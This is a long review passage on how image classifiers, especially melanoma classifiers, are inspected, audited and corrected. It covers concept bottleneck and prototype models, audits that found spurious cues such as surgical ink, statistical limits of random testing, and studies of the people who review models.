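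GPT-4, a language model from 2023, helped when there were few examples and did harm when there were many. The way the researchers used its answers probably made the harm worse. GPT-4 described the example pictures of each concept, and the program deleted the concept if no property appeared in all the descriptions, so one wrong description could remove a good concept. A current model would presumably make fewer such mistakes, but the rule would still be sensitive to each one.

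Deleting the concepts chosen by a simulated human helped in every case. To simulate the human, the researchers trained a decision tree to predict the objects' true properties from the concepts, and deleted the concepts that were unimportant to its predictions. This shows that well-chosen deletions help, but a person looking at pictures might not choose the same ones, because the tree had access to the correct labels.

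The averages come from three trained models whose results differed greatly, with standard deviations often above 25 points, so the small losses from GPT-4 on the easier version could be due to chance. Inspection was useful for deciding which models to discard. Leaving out those whose continuous values looked poorly organised raised the best score on the harder version from 49.0 to 72.7 percent.

### Switching off gray

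Another experiment gave the model a shortcut. The large cubes that defined one class were all gray in the training images but could be any colour in the test images. A neural classifier that used the discovered concepts scored 99.2 percent on held-back images with the shortcut and 79.3 percent on the test images.

The researchers compared two ways to correct the classifier's use of gray. One applied the usual explanation penalty, and the other set the concepts for gray to zero and retrained the classifier. Both improved accuracy on the test images, but setting the concepts to zero improved it more. This makes sense because a classifier can satisfy a penalty while still using gray, but it can't get any information from a value that is always zero. However, the result comes from a single model.

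Switching off a concept also works only if the person finds every copy. For a related classifier, the paper lists five concepts that mattered for the class "large gray cube". Four of them stood for gray, and one of those four also stood for red. Someone who switched off only the first would leave the model three other ways to detect gray, much as Bontempelli and colleagues warned. Switching off all four would also remove some information about red.

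The same explanation contains no concept for "cube", and the researchers interpret the classifier's rule as "a large gray object". The classifier may have ignored shape, since it could tell the three classes apart without it. But the researchers obtained the explanation with integrated gradients and dropped everything below a cut-off, which could also have removed the shape. They needed an attribution method again because the network that used the readable concepts was not itself readable.

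The paper says that the discovered concepts will inevitably need further alignment before they are useful in practice, that human inspection is essential for trusting them, and that a careless or malicious person could make them worse.

### Prototype-Grounded Concept Models

The encoder of an ordinary bottleneck model is a neural network that nobody can read, so a person can't tell what it counts as "stripes". Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues (2026) try to make this visible by defining each concept with pictures in *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment*.

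Their model first uses a segmentation network to cut the image into parts, such as the hair and lips in a photograph of a face. It then compares each part with a fixed set of *prototypes*, which are example pictures learned in training. If $z_i$ is the encoded form of part *i* and $e_j$ that of prototype *j*, the model computes

$$q_{ij}=\frac{\exp\big(\text{sim}(z_i,e_j)\big)}{\sum_{k}\exp\big(\text{sim}(z_i,e_k)\big)},\qquad P(\text{concept } l\mid \text{part } i)=\sum_j q_{ij}\,\pi_{jl}$$

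The weight $q_{ij}$ measures how well the part matches the prototype, and $\pi_{jl}$ is the probability that prototype *j* has concept *l*. The model rounds the result to yes or no before passing it on, which prevents leakage through fractional values.

The *concept alignment table* has a row for each prototype, with its picture and its concepts. One row from the face model shows a piece of hair with the concepts "bangs, blond hair, wavy hair". A person can check that each picture has the listed properties. They can also collect all the prototypes for one concept. If the prototypes for "brown hair" have different hairstyles, the style probably doesn't matter to that concept.

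Colamonaco and colleagues took two steps to make the pictures reliable. Halfway through training, they replaced each prototype with the most similar real image part, so that every row shows something a person can recognise. They also recomputed each prototype's encoded form from its picture, so that the encoding can't contain anything that isn't in the picture.

A person can change a row's concepts, delete a prototype or add a new one, and these edits affect all later predictions. A person can also overrule the model's choice of prototype for a single image, which can correct several concepts at once. This helped on digits and especially on birds, but worked less well than ordinary correction on faces, where the concepts are less closely related.

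The new model was about as accurate as an ordinary bottleneck model on digits and birds, and slightly less accurate on faces. The table gives percentages, and the concept figures are averages of the accuracy on images with each concept and the accuracy on images without it.

| Model | Digits: concepts | Digits: answer | Faces: concepts | Faces: answer | Birds: concepts | Birds: answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
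| Ordinary network | – | 99.2 | – | 84.7 | – | 64.5 |
| Concept bottleneck | 99.2 | 99.6 | 81.3 | 84.0 | 89.9 | 63.6 |
| Prototype-grounded | 99.2 | 99.7 | 78.5 | 83.0 | 90.0 | 63.4 |

To test editing, the researchers mislabelled 30 percent of the 3s as 1s and 30 percent of the 4s as 8s in the training data. Some prototypes then had the wrong digit beside their picture. Deleting these raised concept accuracy on correctly labelled images from 92.9 to 96.9 percent, and relabelling them raised it from 92.8 to 97.8 percent. The method passed this test, in which the right answers were known, but a picture of a 3 labelled "1" is the easiest kind of error to spot in such a table, and the test did not include a shortcut.

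### How much of the model the table verifies

The table shows which pictures define a concept, but not how the model measures similarity. That depends on an encoder, which is a neural network like any other.

The digits with gray corner squares illustrate the gap. Suppose the model treats the whole image as one part, and one prototype is a 3 with a square of shade 180. The table correctly labels this prototype "digit is 3". But if the encoder compares images mainly by the shade of the square, a 7 with that shade will match this prototype, and the model will classify it as a 3. The reviewer has no reason to object, because every row in the table is correct and every 3 in the training images matches a picture of a 3. To discover that the model still uses the square, someone would have to change its shade and see whether the chosen prototype changes.

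The results on faces suggest that this gap matters in practice. The rows that Colamonaco and colleagues show look right, but concept accuracy was only 78.5 percent. Either other rows were wrong or the model often matched parts to the wrong prototypes.

Segmentation helps by removing the rest of the image. If it keeps the digit and removes the square, the encoder never receives the square. Colamonaco and colleagues say this guarantees that the removed pixels were not used for the prediction. That claim is slightly too strong, because the segmentation network processes the whole image to decide where to cut, so the removed pixels can still affect the shape of what remains. Segmentation also can't remove a shortcut within the part it keeps, such as a colour cast over a face.

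The bird experiment used no segmentation. The researchers first trained another network to recognise species and concepts, then built prototypes from its outputs instead of directly from images. One can still look up the photograph behind each prototype, but it shows the whole bird and its surroundings, with no indication of which features mattered.

Checking takes more work as the number of prototypes grows. The digit model had 30, the model for Clevr images 100, the face model 120 and the bird model 350. With the 112 attributes commonly used for these birds, 350 prototypes would mean 39,200 entries to check. A patient team could check them all, but harder tasks would presumably need more prototypes, and using fewer lowers accuracy. Colamonaco and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off. They showed rows from their tables as evidence that people can verify the concepts, but did not test how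 reliably people find errors in them.

"Verifiable" therefore describes the table accurately, but not the whole path from image to concept. To meet the condition Barbiero and colleagues set for a short check, the model would have to match a part to a prototype only when a person would agree that the two share the listed concepts. Checking the table's rows doesn't test whether it does.

### Which premises the two models remove

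Neither model removes any of the six premises completely, but both make some of them easier to check.

| Premise | Neural Concept Binder | Prototype-grounded model |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Comes from whoever edits the concepts | Comes from concept labels, and some wrong labels become visible |
| Meaning | A person has to work it out from examples | The table shows part of it, and the rest depends on the encoder |
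| Faithfulness | The symbols are exactly what later steps receive, but a neural classifier still needs explaining | The chosen prototypes really produce the concepts, but the reason for a match stays hidden |
| Completeness | A person can list every concept, but not everything that triggers it | A person can read every row, but not everything that triggers a match |
| Correction | Edits take effect directly, unless another concept carries the same information | Edits to rows take effect directly, but leave the encoder unchanged |
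| Coverage | Every new object receives the nearest stored concept, however distant | Every new part is matched to existing prototypes, however poorly |

The clearest improvement is that people can correct these models more directly. Deleting a concept or relabeling a prototype changes something the model computes with, whereas penalizing an attribution map changes the model only indirectly.

Coverage improves least. The digit model's prototype weights always add up to 1, so it would still match a letter A to some mixture of digits. The Neural Concept Binder likewise assigns an unfamiliar object to the nearest stored concept. A developer could add a rule that rejects distant matches, but the distance depends on the same encoder, which may place an unfamiliar object close to a familiar one.

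## Audits of medical and other models trained on real data

Researchers who plant a gray square or a wrong label can count how many of their own faults a method finds. A classifier trained on ordinary hospital photographs has no such list of known faults. Auditors can confirm each fault they find by changing the cue and checking the output, but they can't look up how many they missed. Further tests can expose a false alarm, but they reveal an overlooked fault only if somebody happens to look in the right place. For example, researchers have audited melanoma classifiers in several different ways and found different sets of faults.

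### Ink on the skin

Doctors sometimes mark a suspicious mole with violet ink. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) tested whether the ink affected a network that already had European approval as a medical device. The researchers photographed 130 moles, 23 of them melanomas, with and without ink. They also cropped the pictures to remove the ink. *Specificity* is the share of benign moles that the network cleared.

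| Pictures | Melanomas caught, of 23 | Benign moles cleared, of 107 | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 22 | 90 | 84.1% |
| With ink | 23 | 49 | 45.8% |
| Cropped | 23 | 104 | 97.2% |

The ink raised the number of false alarms from 17 to 58. Since the moles were the same, this is strong evidence that the network relied on the ink. The researchers suggest that its training images may have shown ink mostly beside melanomas. Gradient maps also highlighted the markings, but by then the researchers already knew to look there.

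In the last row of the table, the cropped pictures caused only 3 false alarms, far fewer than the 17 from pictures that never had any ink. Something besides the ink that the researchers suspected must also have been raising the scores, either in the surroundings or in how large the mole appeared. Cropping changes both, so these figures can't separate them.

### Five skin classifiers and two dermatologists

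In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023) tried to find out which features classifiers use without starting from a list of suspected features. They audited two smartphone apps (Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection), two academic classifiers (DeepDerm and ModelDerm) and SIIM-ISIC, a classifier they built to mimic the winner of a 2020 competition.

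For each classifier, the researchers trained generative models to redraw a photograph until the classifier's output changed. This produced a pair of pictures from each photograph, one classified as benign and the other as malignant. A generator can easily change details that don't affect the classifier's output, so they altered its training to discourage this. Two dermatologists, working independently and blind, examined thousands of these pictures. They described the differences in their own words and said which picture looked more like a melanoma.

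The dermatologists recorded darker pigment in the lesion more often than any other feature, in the majority of pairs. Darker pigment usually pushed the classifiers towards "malignant", as it would push a dermatologist. The exception was ModelDerm on images taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument. ModelDerm had never trained on such images. Some classifiers also used atypical pigment networks or a blue-white veil, as dermatologists do.

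The classifiers also used cues outside the lesion. Hair usually counted towards "benign" in dermatoscope pictures but could count towards "malignant" in ordinary photographs. Skin grooves made Scanoma and ModelDerm more likely to answer "benign". In ordinary photographs, darker background skin consistently counted towards "malignant", most prominently for SIIM-ISIC, which had been trained only on light skin. The generated pictures can't show whether the classifiers were responding to skin tone or to lighting, since either can darken the background. Responding to either would be a serious problem for patients with dark skin.

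DeGrave and colleagues checked one of these findings directly by shifting the colour of all 20,260 dermatoscope images and recording how the outputs changed. Pinker images shifted DeepDerm's output towards "benign" and Scanoma's towards "malignant", as expected from the dermatologists' notes. The researchers treat this as validation of the attributes in general, which is too strong a conclusion. Colour is easy to change by itself, but no reliable method existed for adding a pigment network without changing anything else, so most of the other findings were not checked this way.

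The audit also raises doubts about whether a model should match human knowledge. Scanoma agreed best with the dermatologists about which picture looked malignant, yet other classifiers were more accurate. Scanoma also wrongly flagged a benign lesion because of its dark pigment and atypical network, and the dermatologists on the team said they would have ordered a biopsy for the same reason. Correcting Scanoma's reasons to match the dermatologists' wouldn't have prevented that error, because they already matched.

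DeGrave and colleagues acknowledge that their method could miss some of what a network uses. A dermatologist may not notice, or have a word for, a pattern that only a network uses. A change too subtle for a person to see can also greatly affect the output. The method provides little information about things that rarely appear in the images, such as the coloured patches beside some lesions.

The final version of *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* appeared in December 2023. Its pigment finding has since become harder to interpret, because the matched-control study of 2026 found that even networks trained on shuffled labels often respond to darker pigment. Developers don't always test their explanations. *Design of a feature-optimized hybrid CNN–Transformer model for melanoma-vs.-non-melanoma classification* presents a classifier that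 missed only 29 of 679 melanomas, but its developers didn't test whether its attribution maps were faithful or how experts interpreted them. They acknowledge this and don't claim that the classifier is transparent.

### Labelling a network's parts with a second network

A newer kind of audit starts from the inside of the network and tries to cover all of it. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, use a second network to label each neuron. SemanticLens works as follows:

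1. For each neuron, the program finds the images that activate it most. An attribution method picks out the part of each image that matters to the neuron, and the program crops the image to that part.
2. A *foundation model* such as CLIP, which has learned to place pictures close to matching text, converts each crop into a list of numbers. The average of these lists is the neuron's embedding, $\vartheta_k$.
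3. People write lists of valid and spurious concepts, such as "ragged border" and "ruler visible". The foundation model converts these phrases into numbers of the same kind.
4. The program compares the neuron with every phrase, and a separate calculation estimates how much the neuron contributes to each prediction.

The comparison gives each neuron a score for the valid list,

$$a_k^{\text{valid}}=\max_{v\,\in\,\text{valid}}\big\{s(v,\vartheta_k)-s(\vartheta_0,\vartheta_k)\big\},$$

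and a matching score for the spurious list. Here *s* is cosine similarity, which runs from −1 to 1, and $\vartheta_0$ is the embedding of an empty phrase. Suppose a neuron's similarity is 0.27 to "ruler visible", its closest spurious phrase, 0.20 to "ragged border", its closest valid one, and 0.22 to the empty phrase. Its spurious score is 0.05 and its valid score is −0.02, so it probably detects rulers. If both scores are below zero, a person should look at the neuron's pictures.

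That last rule lets SemanticLens find faults that nobody has named. In a network that recognises everyday objects, Dreyer and colleagues looked at neurons that contributed to the answer "ox" but matched none of the team's phrases. The pictures for these neurons showed Indian people, palm trees and watermarks, which often appear with oxen in the training images.

They then generated pictures with such cues but no ox. When a picture contained only one cue (a person, a palm tree or a cart), the network nearly always gave it a lower "ox" score than it gave to real oxen. When a picture contained all three, the network ranked "ox" among its top five of a thousand possible answers more than half the time. Testing the cues separately would have given little cause for concern.

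The researchers repeated the audit for 26 other kinds of object and found that recognition of every one depended partly on spurious or background features, such as snow for "shovel" and a child for "screwdriver". The exact extent of this dependence varies with which concepts are listed as valid. The valid concepts for "shovel" include "dark footstep", which is hard to defend as a property of a shovel.

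### A melanoma classifier and the ABCDE rule

Dermatologists teach the signs of melanoma as the ABCDE rule. Dreyer and colleagues turned this rule into phrases and compared them with the neurons of a melanoma classifier. They had trained the classifier on ISIC19, the skin-lesion dataset used in the revision experiments.

| Letter | Sign | Examples of phrases |
|---|---|---|
| A | Asymmetry | asymmetric lesion, irregular pigment network |
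| B | Border | ragged border, notched border |
| C | Colour | blue-white veil, shades of brown |
| D | Diameter | large lesion, larger than 6 mm |
| E | Evolving | bleeding, crusty surface |

This is only roughly what a dermatologist checks. "Evolving" means that a mole changes over time, which a single photograph can't show. A network also can't tell whether a mole is wider than 6 mm unless it can work out the scale of the picture.

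The researchers also listed signs of other skin conditions. To check for faults found in earlier classifiers, they added about two dozen phrases for previously reported spurious cues, including hair, rulers, band-aids, dark corners and ink.

The classifier had learned several valid concepts. Some neurons matched "blue-white veil" and "irregular streaks", which are signs of melanoma, and others matched "regular border", a sign of a harmless lesion. But it also had neurons for red skin, blue band-aids and measurement scales. Red skin and band-aids contributed strongly to the answer "other" (not melanoma), and scales contributed slightly more to "melanoma".

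A band-aid beside a melanoma might make the classifier call the melanoma harmless. The researchers couldn't test this with the ordinary test images, because none showed a melanoma with a band-aid or with red skin. They therefore copied band-aids and rulers from other images into clean ones, and tinted clean images red.

They tried two corrections. One was *pruning*, which meant switching off the 40 neurons (out of 512 in the layer before the output) that matched the spurious cues. The other was removing the affected training images and retraining the network with artificial artefacts pasted in at random. Both corrections slightly raised accuracy on clean images, most of all for melanoma, where it went from 71.4 to 72.8 percent. Retraining also made the classifier much less sensitive to the artefacts, but pruning hardly did. After pruning, a red tint still cut accuracy on harmless lesions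 by more than 20 percent.

Pruning probably failed because other neurons also responded to redness, even though it wasn't the label that matched them best. Someone who saw only the list of labels would have thought the problem was solved, as would someone who saw only the corrected attribution maps in the ISIC19 revision experiments. The red tint is a slightly unfair test, though, because it covers the lesion as well as the skin around it. The colour of a lesion is a legitimate sign, so a perfect classifier might also respond to the tint a little.

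### The second model as judge of meaning

In this audit, "blue-white veil" means whatever the foundation model places near those words. Dreyer and colleagues used a foundation model trained on skin lesions, which should represent veils better than a general one. But if most of the veils in its training images appeared in photographs with dark corners, it might place dark corners near "blue-white veil", and the audit would then record a neuron for dark corners as valid medical knowledge. This could happen even if the foundation model and the audited model were trained on different images, since cameras and clinics of the same type could produce the same link between veils and dark corners.

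The labels can also depend on small differences in wording. The researchers list "white dots" as a possible sign of disease and "white spots" as spurious. A foundation model presumably places the two phrases close together, so a tiny difference in similarity could determine whether a neuron counts as a fault.

Dreyer and colleagues tested the labels on networks that recognise everyday objects. They used an image generator to make 40 pictures for each phrase and measured how strongly a neuron responded to them. A label scores 1 if its pictures activate the neuron more than those for any other phrase, and 0 if they activate it least.

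| Network | Object names | Detailed labels, such as parts and textures |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet101v2 | 0.77 | 0.55 |
| VGG-16 | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| VGG-16, random labels | 0.18 | 0.20 |

The labels are clearly better than chance but often not the best available. The melanoma classifier uses the VGG-16 design, and its concepts are more like parts and textures than whole objects, so the lowest SemanticLens score may be the most relevant. The researchers could not run this test on skin lesions because they had no suitable image generator. The score also depends on the foundation model. Averaged over five networks and three sets of labels, it was 0.54 with one and 0.49 with another.

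A label also describes only a neuron's strongest responses. In the melanoma audit, the label came from 20 of 2,533 images, and the neuron may respond to something else in the rest. Averaging can hide a second meaning even among those 20. The paper labels neuron 179 of the object network "long fur" in one passage and "Indian person" in another. This may be a numbering error, but it is quite possible that the neuron responds to both.

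The paper describes SemanticLens as working without human input. This is true of the labelling, but people still write the lists, look at unmatched neurons and decide which concepts are faults. SemanticLens helps people sort thousands of neurons quickly and find those worth testing. The evidence that a fault matters comes from the test, as it did with the ink.

### Changing the lighting instead of opening the network

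Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI*, present ModelAuditor, a program that tests a classifier on altered images without examining its internals. It uses a language model to plan the audit. The user describes where the classifier will be used, and two agents debate which changes to the images would be realistic there and which performance measures matter. The program then applies the changes, runs hundreds of tests and writes a report. An audit takes less than ten minutes and costs under 50 cents.

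In one audit, the user planned to use the SIIM-ISIC classifier on smartphone pictures from rural clinics. Modest changes in brightness reduced the share of melanomas the classifier detected from 0.59 to 0.47. The classifier also worked best when the lesion was centred and slightly enlarged, and it was overconfident.

According to the program's written report, the classifier "would miss every third melanoma" under typical clinic lighting. But its sensitivity under that lighting was 0.47, which means it would miss 53 percent of melanomas, and it was already missing 41 percent before the lighting changed. The report understated the miss rate, so anyone who uses such a tool should read the measurements.

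The classifier also does worse on a separate collection, Fitzpatrick17k, which Kuhn and Buettner take as confirmation of these findings. That collection contains badly lit and off-centre pictures, but it also consists of ordinary photographs instead of dermatoscope images and includes more skin tones. The result therefore doesn't show how much of the drop comes from lighting or framing.

They also used the audits to choose new training images. They trained networks to detect cancer in tissue slides from four hospitals and tested them on slides from a fifth, which prepared its slides differently. Retraining with the recommended changes recovered up to 15 percent of the accuracy lost at the fifth hospital. A fresh copy of the agent then audited one of the retrained networks and concluded that it could "perform consistently with different scanning equipment and preparation methods". The network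 had improved, but "consistently" is too strong because at least 85 percent of the accuracy loss remained.

ModelAuditor can test only the changes that its agents select. In an example debate about dermatoscope images, the agents chose ten, including brightness, hue, blur, zoom and rotation. None of the ten adds ink, a ruler or a band-aid, so a classifier with the fault found in 2019 could pass. The two audits of SIIM-ISIC both found that lighting mattered, but only DeGrave and colleagues found that the model used hair and the darkness of the surrounding skin, and only Kuhn and Buettner found problems with framing and confidence.

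### How much a clean random sample covers

With random testing, no one has to guess what might go wrong. Suppose a hospital draws 300 cases at random from its own patients and the classifier gets them all right. The hospital can then be 95 percent confident that the classifier fails on no more than about 1 percent of such cases, without knowing anything about how the classifier reaches its answers.

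But a bound of 1 percent leaves room for rare and predictable failures. If some situation occurs once in 1,000 cases, the chance that 300 random cases don't include it is

$$0.999^{300}\approx 0.74.$$

Even if the classifier failed every time the situation occurred, the hospital would still have roughly a three-in-four chance of seeing no example in its sample. In 50,000 cases, the classifier would fail this way about 50 times. The hospital would need 2,995 random cases for a 95 percent chance of including at least one.

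The bound is also much weaker for patients who have melanoma. The review *Performance of Commercial Dermatoscopic Systems That Incorporate Artificial Intelligence* includes a British site where 140 of 4,635 lesions were melanomas. At that rate, 300 random lesions would include about nine melanomas. Even if the classifier caught all nine, it could still miss up to 28 percent of melanomas at the same level of confidence. To get a useful bound on missed melanomas, a hospital has to test the classifier on several hundred melanomas.

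Neither the 1 percent nor the 0.74 carries over when conditions change. The overall failure rate is a weighted sum,

$$p=\sum_s q_s\,f_s,$$

where $q_s$ is how often situation *s* occurs and $f_s$ is how often the classifier fails in it. A random sample estimates only the total, for the values that held when somebody drew the sample.

Moving a model to another hospital changes the frequencies $q_s$. In the ink study, the network raised a false alarm for 15.9 percent of benign moles without ink and 54.2 percent with it. If one hospital marks one benign mole in 1,000, the overall false alarm rate is still 15.9 percent, and a sample of 300 will probably contain no ink. If another hospital marks 30 percent of them, the rate is 0.7 × 15.9 + 0.3 × 54.2, or about 27 percent. This calculation is possible only for a situation that somebody has identified and tested separately. Even a sample of a million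 cases from the old hospital would not contain situations that occur only at the new one.

Developers often don't test their models at another hospital. *Machine learning-based assessment of tumor-infiltrating lymphocytes in breast cancer histopathology*, a review of programs that find immune cells in tumours, reports that only 32 percent of studies in its detection and classification group tested their models on outside data. Many of these programs use colour to tell cells apart, but the colour of a stained slide varies with the batch of stain, the laboratory's procedure and the scanner.

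A new camera can alter every image slightly, so it may change the failure rate in all situations at once. The commercial review includes a test in which one melanoma system caught 78.5 percent of melanomas with an iPhone, 74.5 percent with a digital SLR camera and 71.1 percent with a Samsung Galaxy phone. Each figure has a margin of error of roughly 10 points, so the differences could be due to chance. A hospital would need a larger test with each camera to find out whether they are real.

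Updating the model changes the failure rates $f_s$ directly. At the British site, version A of the same commercial system correctly cleared 58.8 percent of lesions that weren't melanomas (95 percent confidence interval 57.4 to 60.2), and version B cleared 80.9 percent. The patients also differed, so the software may not explain the whole improvement. Version A's interval was narrow, based on 4,495 lesions, but it could not be used to predict how version B would perform. An update could also have lowered the rate by as much.

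Switching to a different type of model can introduce failures that tests designed for the old type did not need to cover. *AI in Dermato-Oncology* tested three general vision-language models on skin lesions and found that a single misleading word in the image or its metadata reduced their accuracy to almost zero without lowering their reported confidence.

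## Studies of the people who inspect and correct

Inspecting and correcting a model works only if people notice when its reasons are wrong, correct them well, and have true beliefs about the task. Researchers have tested how well volunteers, from crowd workers to dermatologists, notice and correct wrong reasons. Evidence about whether people's beliefs are true comes from cases where experts, datasets and official classifications disagree.

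### Seeing a wrong reason and acting on it

Noticing a wrong reason doesn't always lead people to reject the model. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The testers saw pictures of dogs, the classifier's predictions and attribution maps, then rated from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend the classifier for sale. These were the median ratings:

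| Classifier | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relies on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained on some wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

For every kind of map, most people who saw the background classifier said the map did not highlight the part of the picture they expected. Some still recommended the classifier, and with integrated gradients it got the same median rating as the normal one. People rejected the mislabelled classifier more firmly, mainly because they could see that its predictions were wrong. They would not see such errors from a classifier that relies on a shortcut as long as the test pictures contain that shortcut.

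Other experiments test people's understanding of a model by asking them to predict its answers. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021), which had 173 participants, no type of explanation helped people predict a model's answers about hotel reviews. Some types helped them edit a review to make the model less confident.

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) compared four groups of participants, whose explanations were correct 100, 85, 70 or 55 percent of the time. Participants had 20 practice rounds, with feedback after each prediction. Only the 100 percent group did reliably better than chance, from the seventh round on. Towards the end, the 85 percent group did slightly better than the 70 and 55 percent groups, but its results were still compatible with guessing. The analysis was exploratory, and larger groups might show some learning at 85 percent. Still, it suggests that explanations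 that are usually correct may teach a reviewer much less than explanations that are always correct.

Correct explanations can also do harm if they are too complicated. In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) taught people a game equivalent to noughts and crosses, using rules that a program had learned. Short rules that were easy to carry out helped people play better than they did after learning alone, while complex rules made them play significantly worse.

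### Dermatologists and Blackjack players

Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, studied people making decisions with the help of a concept bottleneck model. Twelve doctors, consultants and trainees with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten photographs as melanoma or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. They saw the model's answer and its concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale". They could also change a concept's value with a slider and see whether the answer changed. The model was right about seven of the ten photographs.

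The experts agreed with the model's first answer on 81.8 percent of the 88 photographs where they left the sliders alone, and on 65.6 percent of the 32 where they moved one. Furby and colleagues conclude that using the sliders brought people's trust closer to the model's real accuracy of 70 percent. But an expert who already doubts an answer is more likely to use the sliders. Accuracy was nearly the same for the seven experts who used the sliders (78.6 percent) and the five who didn't (78.0 percent). No expert worked without the model, so the experiment can't show whether the model helped them.

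In the second experiment, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played 15 games of Blackjack. A model suggested moves in every game after the first. The correct move was the one given in a published strategy guide. Of the two models used, one chose correctly for 98.9 percent of its test images and the other for only 81.3 percent, because its training images showed aces and sevens in a different design. The table gives percentages for the groups that did not see attribution maps.

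| What players had | Accurate model: agreement | Accurate model: correct moves | Weaker model: agreement | Weaker model: correct moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested move only | 79.8 | 84.6 | 70.4 | 78.1 |
| Move and concepts | 84.5 | 91.0 | 73.9 | 81.4 |
| Sliders too, but unused | 78.8 | 86.6 | 74.8 | 75.7 |
| Sliders too, and used | 92.9 | 83.8 | 76.2 | 84.3 |

Agreement is a share of all moves, while accuracy is an average over players, so comparing figures within a column is safer than comparing them across a row. Showing players the concepts raised both agreement and accuracy, but the evidence is fairly weak because the p-values were 0.036 and 0.042 and the study ran many tests.

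Using the sliders raised players' agreement with the model but had no significant effect on accuracy. Part of the rise comes from how Furby and colleagues measured agreement. They counted a move as agreement if it matched the model's suggestion either before or after an adjustment. A player could also adjust the concepts until the model suggested the move they already wanted. Across all groups, players used the sliders on 60 moves. They agreed with the first suggestion on 46 and with the last on 50.

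The dermatology experiment also tests a common argument for bottleneck models, that correcting their concepts makes their answers more accurate. Earlier evidence for this came from programs that filled in the true concept values. When the experts changed the values, the concepts generally became more accurate but the model's diagnoses did not. Only 14 of their 93 changes altered the diagnosis. Furby and colleagues suggest that the model combines concepts differently from the experts. If so, an expert can correct a concept without affecting the diagnosis.

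### People who repaired a model

*From Attribution to Action* (Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues, 2026) studied eight machine-learning practitioners as they tried to repair the image-and-text model CLIP. In one task, text in a picture made CLIP ignore what the picture showed. In the other, replacing a man with a woman shifted CLIP's prediction of the person's job towards a lower-status one. Participants first examined which internal components had contributed to a prediction, then got controls to weaken a component, switch it off or double its strength.

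Seven of the eight participants recognised the problem with the writing, and all eight recognised the gender bias. All of them corrected the predictions, in an average of 2.1 attempts for the first task and 1.5 for the second. But they knew the right answer, so they could keep changing components until CLIP gave it. One participant corrected the predictions in the first task on the fourth attempt without working out what was wrong. Another strengthened the components for bananas and cities until CLIP answered "Banana" and "Berlin", but CLIP still responded to the writing.

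The flaws were easy to see, and nobody tested the repairs on other pictures. Three participants said that fixing one prediction might not fix others, and three worried that changing one component could disturb the rest.

In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2025), six people each inspected two kinds of bottleneck model on two datasets with known shortcuts. PIP-Net displays its concepts as patches from training images, while Post-hoc CBM uses words. One dataset, Waterbirds, usually shows water birds in front of water and land birds in front of land. The participants marked concepts that seemed irrelevant to the task. The researchers removed those concepts, retrained the models either in the ordinary way or with a new method called CBDebug, and tested them on new pictures. The table gives each model's accuracy, in percent, on the group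 of pictures where it did worst.

| Model and dataset | Original | Concepts removed | Removed, ordinary retraining | Removed, CBDebug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIP-Net, Waterbirds | 71.9 | 74.4 | 72.5 | 79.4 |
| PIP-Net, MetaShift | 52.4 | 55.0 | 53.3 | 57.3 |
| Post-hoc CBM, Waterbirds | 25.8 | 13.9 | 33.2 | 51.9 |
| Post-hoc CBM, MetaShift | 84.5 | 73.9 | 84.4 | 89.3 |

Removing the marked concepts made Post-hoc CBM worse, probably because it had few good concepts left. Ordinary retraining let the shortcut return through other concepts. On Waterbirds, for example, the retrained model used "water" and "bamboo" in place of concepts such as "beach" and "forest".

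CBDebug uses the marks to change how much each training picture counts. A program learns to tell the real dataset from a copy with shuffled labels, using only each picture's label and its values for the marked concepts. If the program gives a picture the probability η of coming from the shuffled copy, its weight is

$$u=\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}.$$

Suppose half the birds are water birds, and 95 percent of each kind appear in front of their usual background. Water birds in front of water then make up 47.5 percent of the real data but only 25 percent of the shuffled copy, so each gets a weight of 25/47.5, or about 0.53. Water birds in front of land make up 2.5 percent of the real data, so each gets a weight of 10. After weighting, the background no longer predicts the bird. CBDebug also mixes images of the marked concepts into some pictures, mostly those with low weights.

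This is good evidence that real people's feedback can improve a model's behaviour. But the participants had instructions to look for spurious concepts, in datasets chosen because they contain an obvious one. The experiment doesn't show whether they would find a subtle shortcut, or how many useful concepts they would remove from a sound model. A language model that marked the concepts for Post-hoc CBM did about as well as the people. With its marks, CBDebug reached 58.3 percent on Waterbirds and 87.5 percent on MetaShift. The results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 16.2 points for the 51.9 percent in the table.

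### When the program chooses what the reviewer sees

In the usual form of explanatory interactive learning, the program chooses which examples to show the user. *Toward Machine-Guided, Human-Initiated Explanatory Interactive Learning* (Popordanoska, Kumar and Teso, 2020) points out that this can produce *narrative bias*, in which the chosen examples make the model look better than it is.

Their example is a plane with 941 blue points and 100 red ones. The red points lie in 25 small patches. After training on about ten points, a classifier has found a few red patches and confidently labels everything else blue. A common strategy is to ask the reviewer about the points the classifier is least certain about. These lie around the patches it has already found, so it soon labels them correctly and gives good explanations for them. The reviewer sees a steadily improving classifier and has no reason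 to suspect that it has missed most of the red patches.

If the classifier has learned five of the patches, it misses about 80 of the 100 red points but still labels about 92 percent of all points correctly. A reviewer could estimate its error rate from a random sample, but not from the program's own questions. The statistical bounds for random testing therefore don't apply to the examples a reviewer approves in the loop, however many there are.

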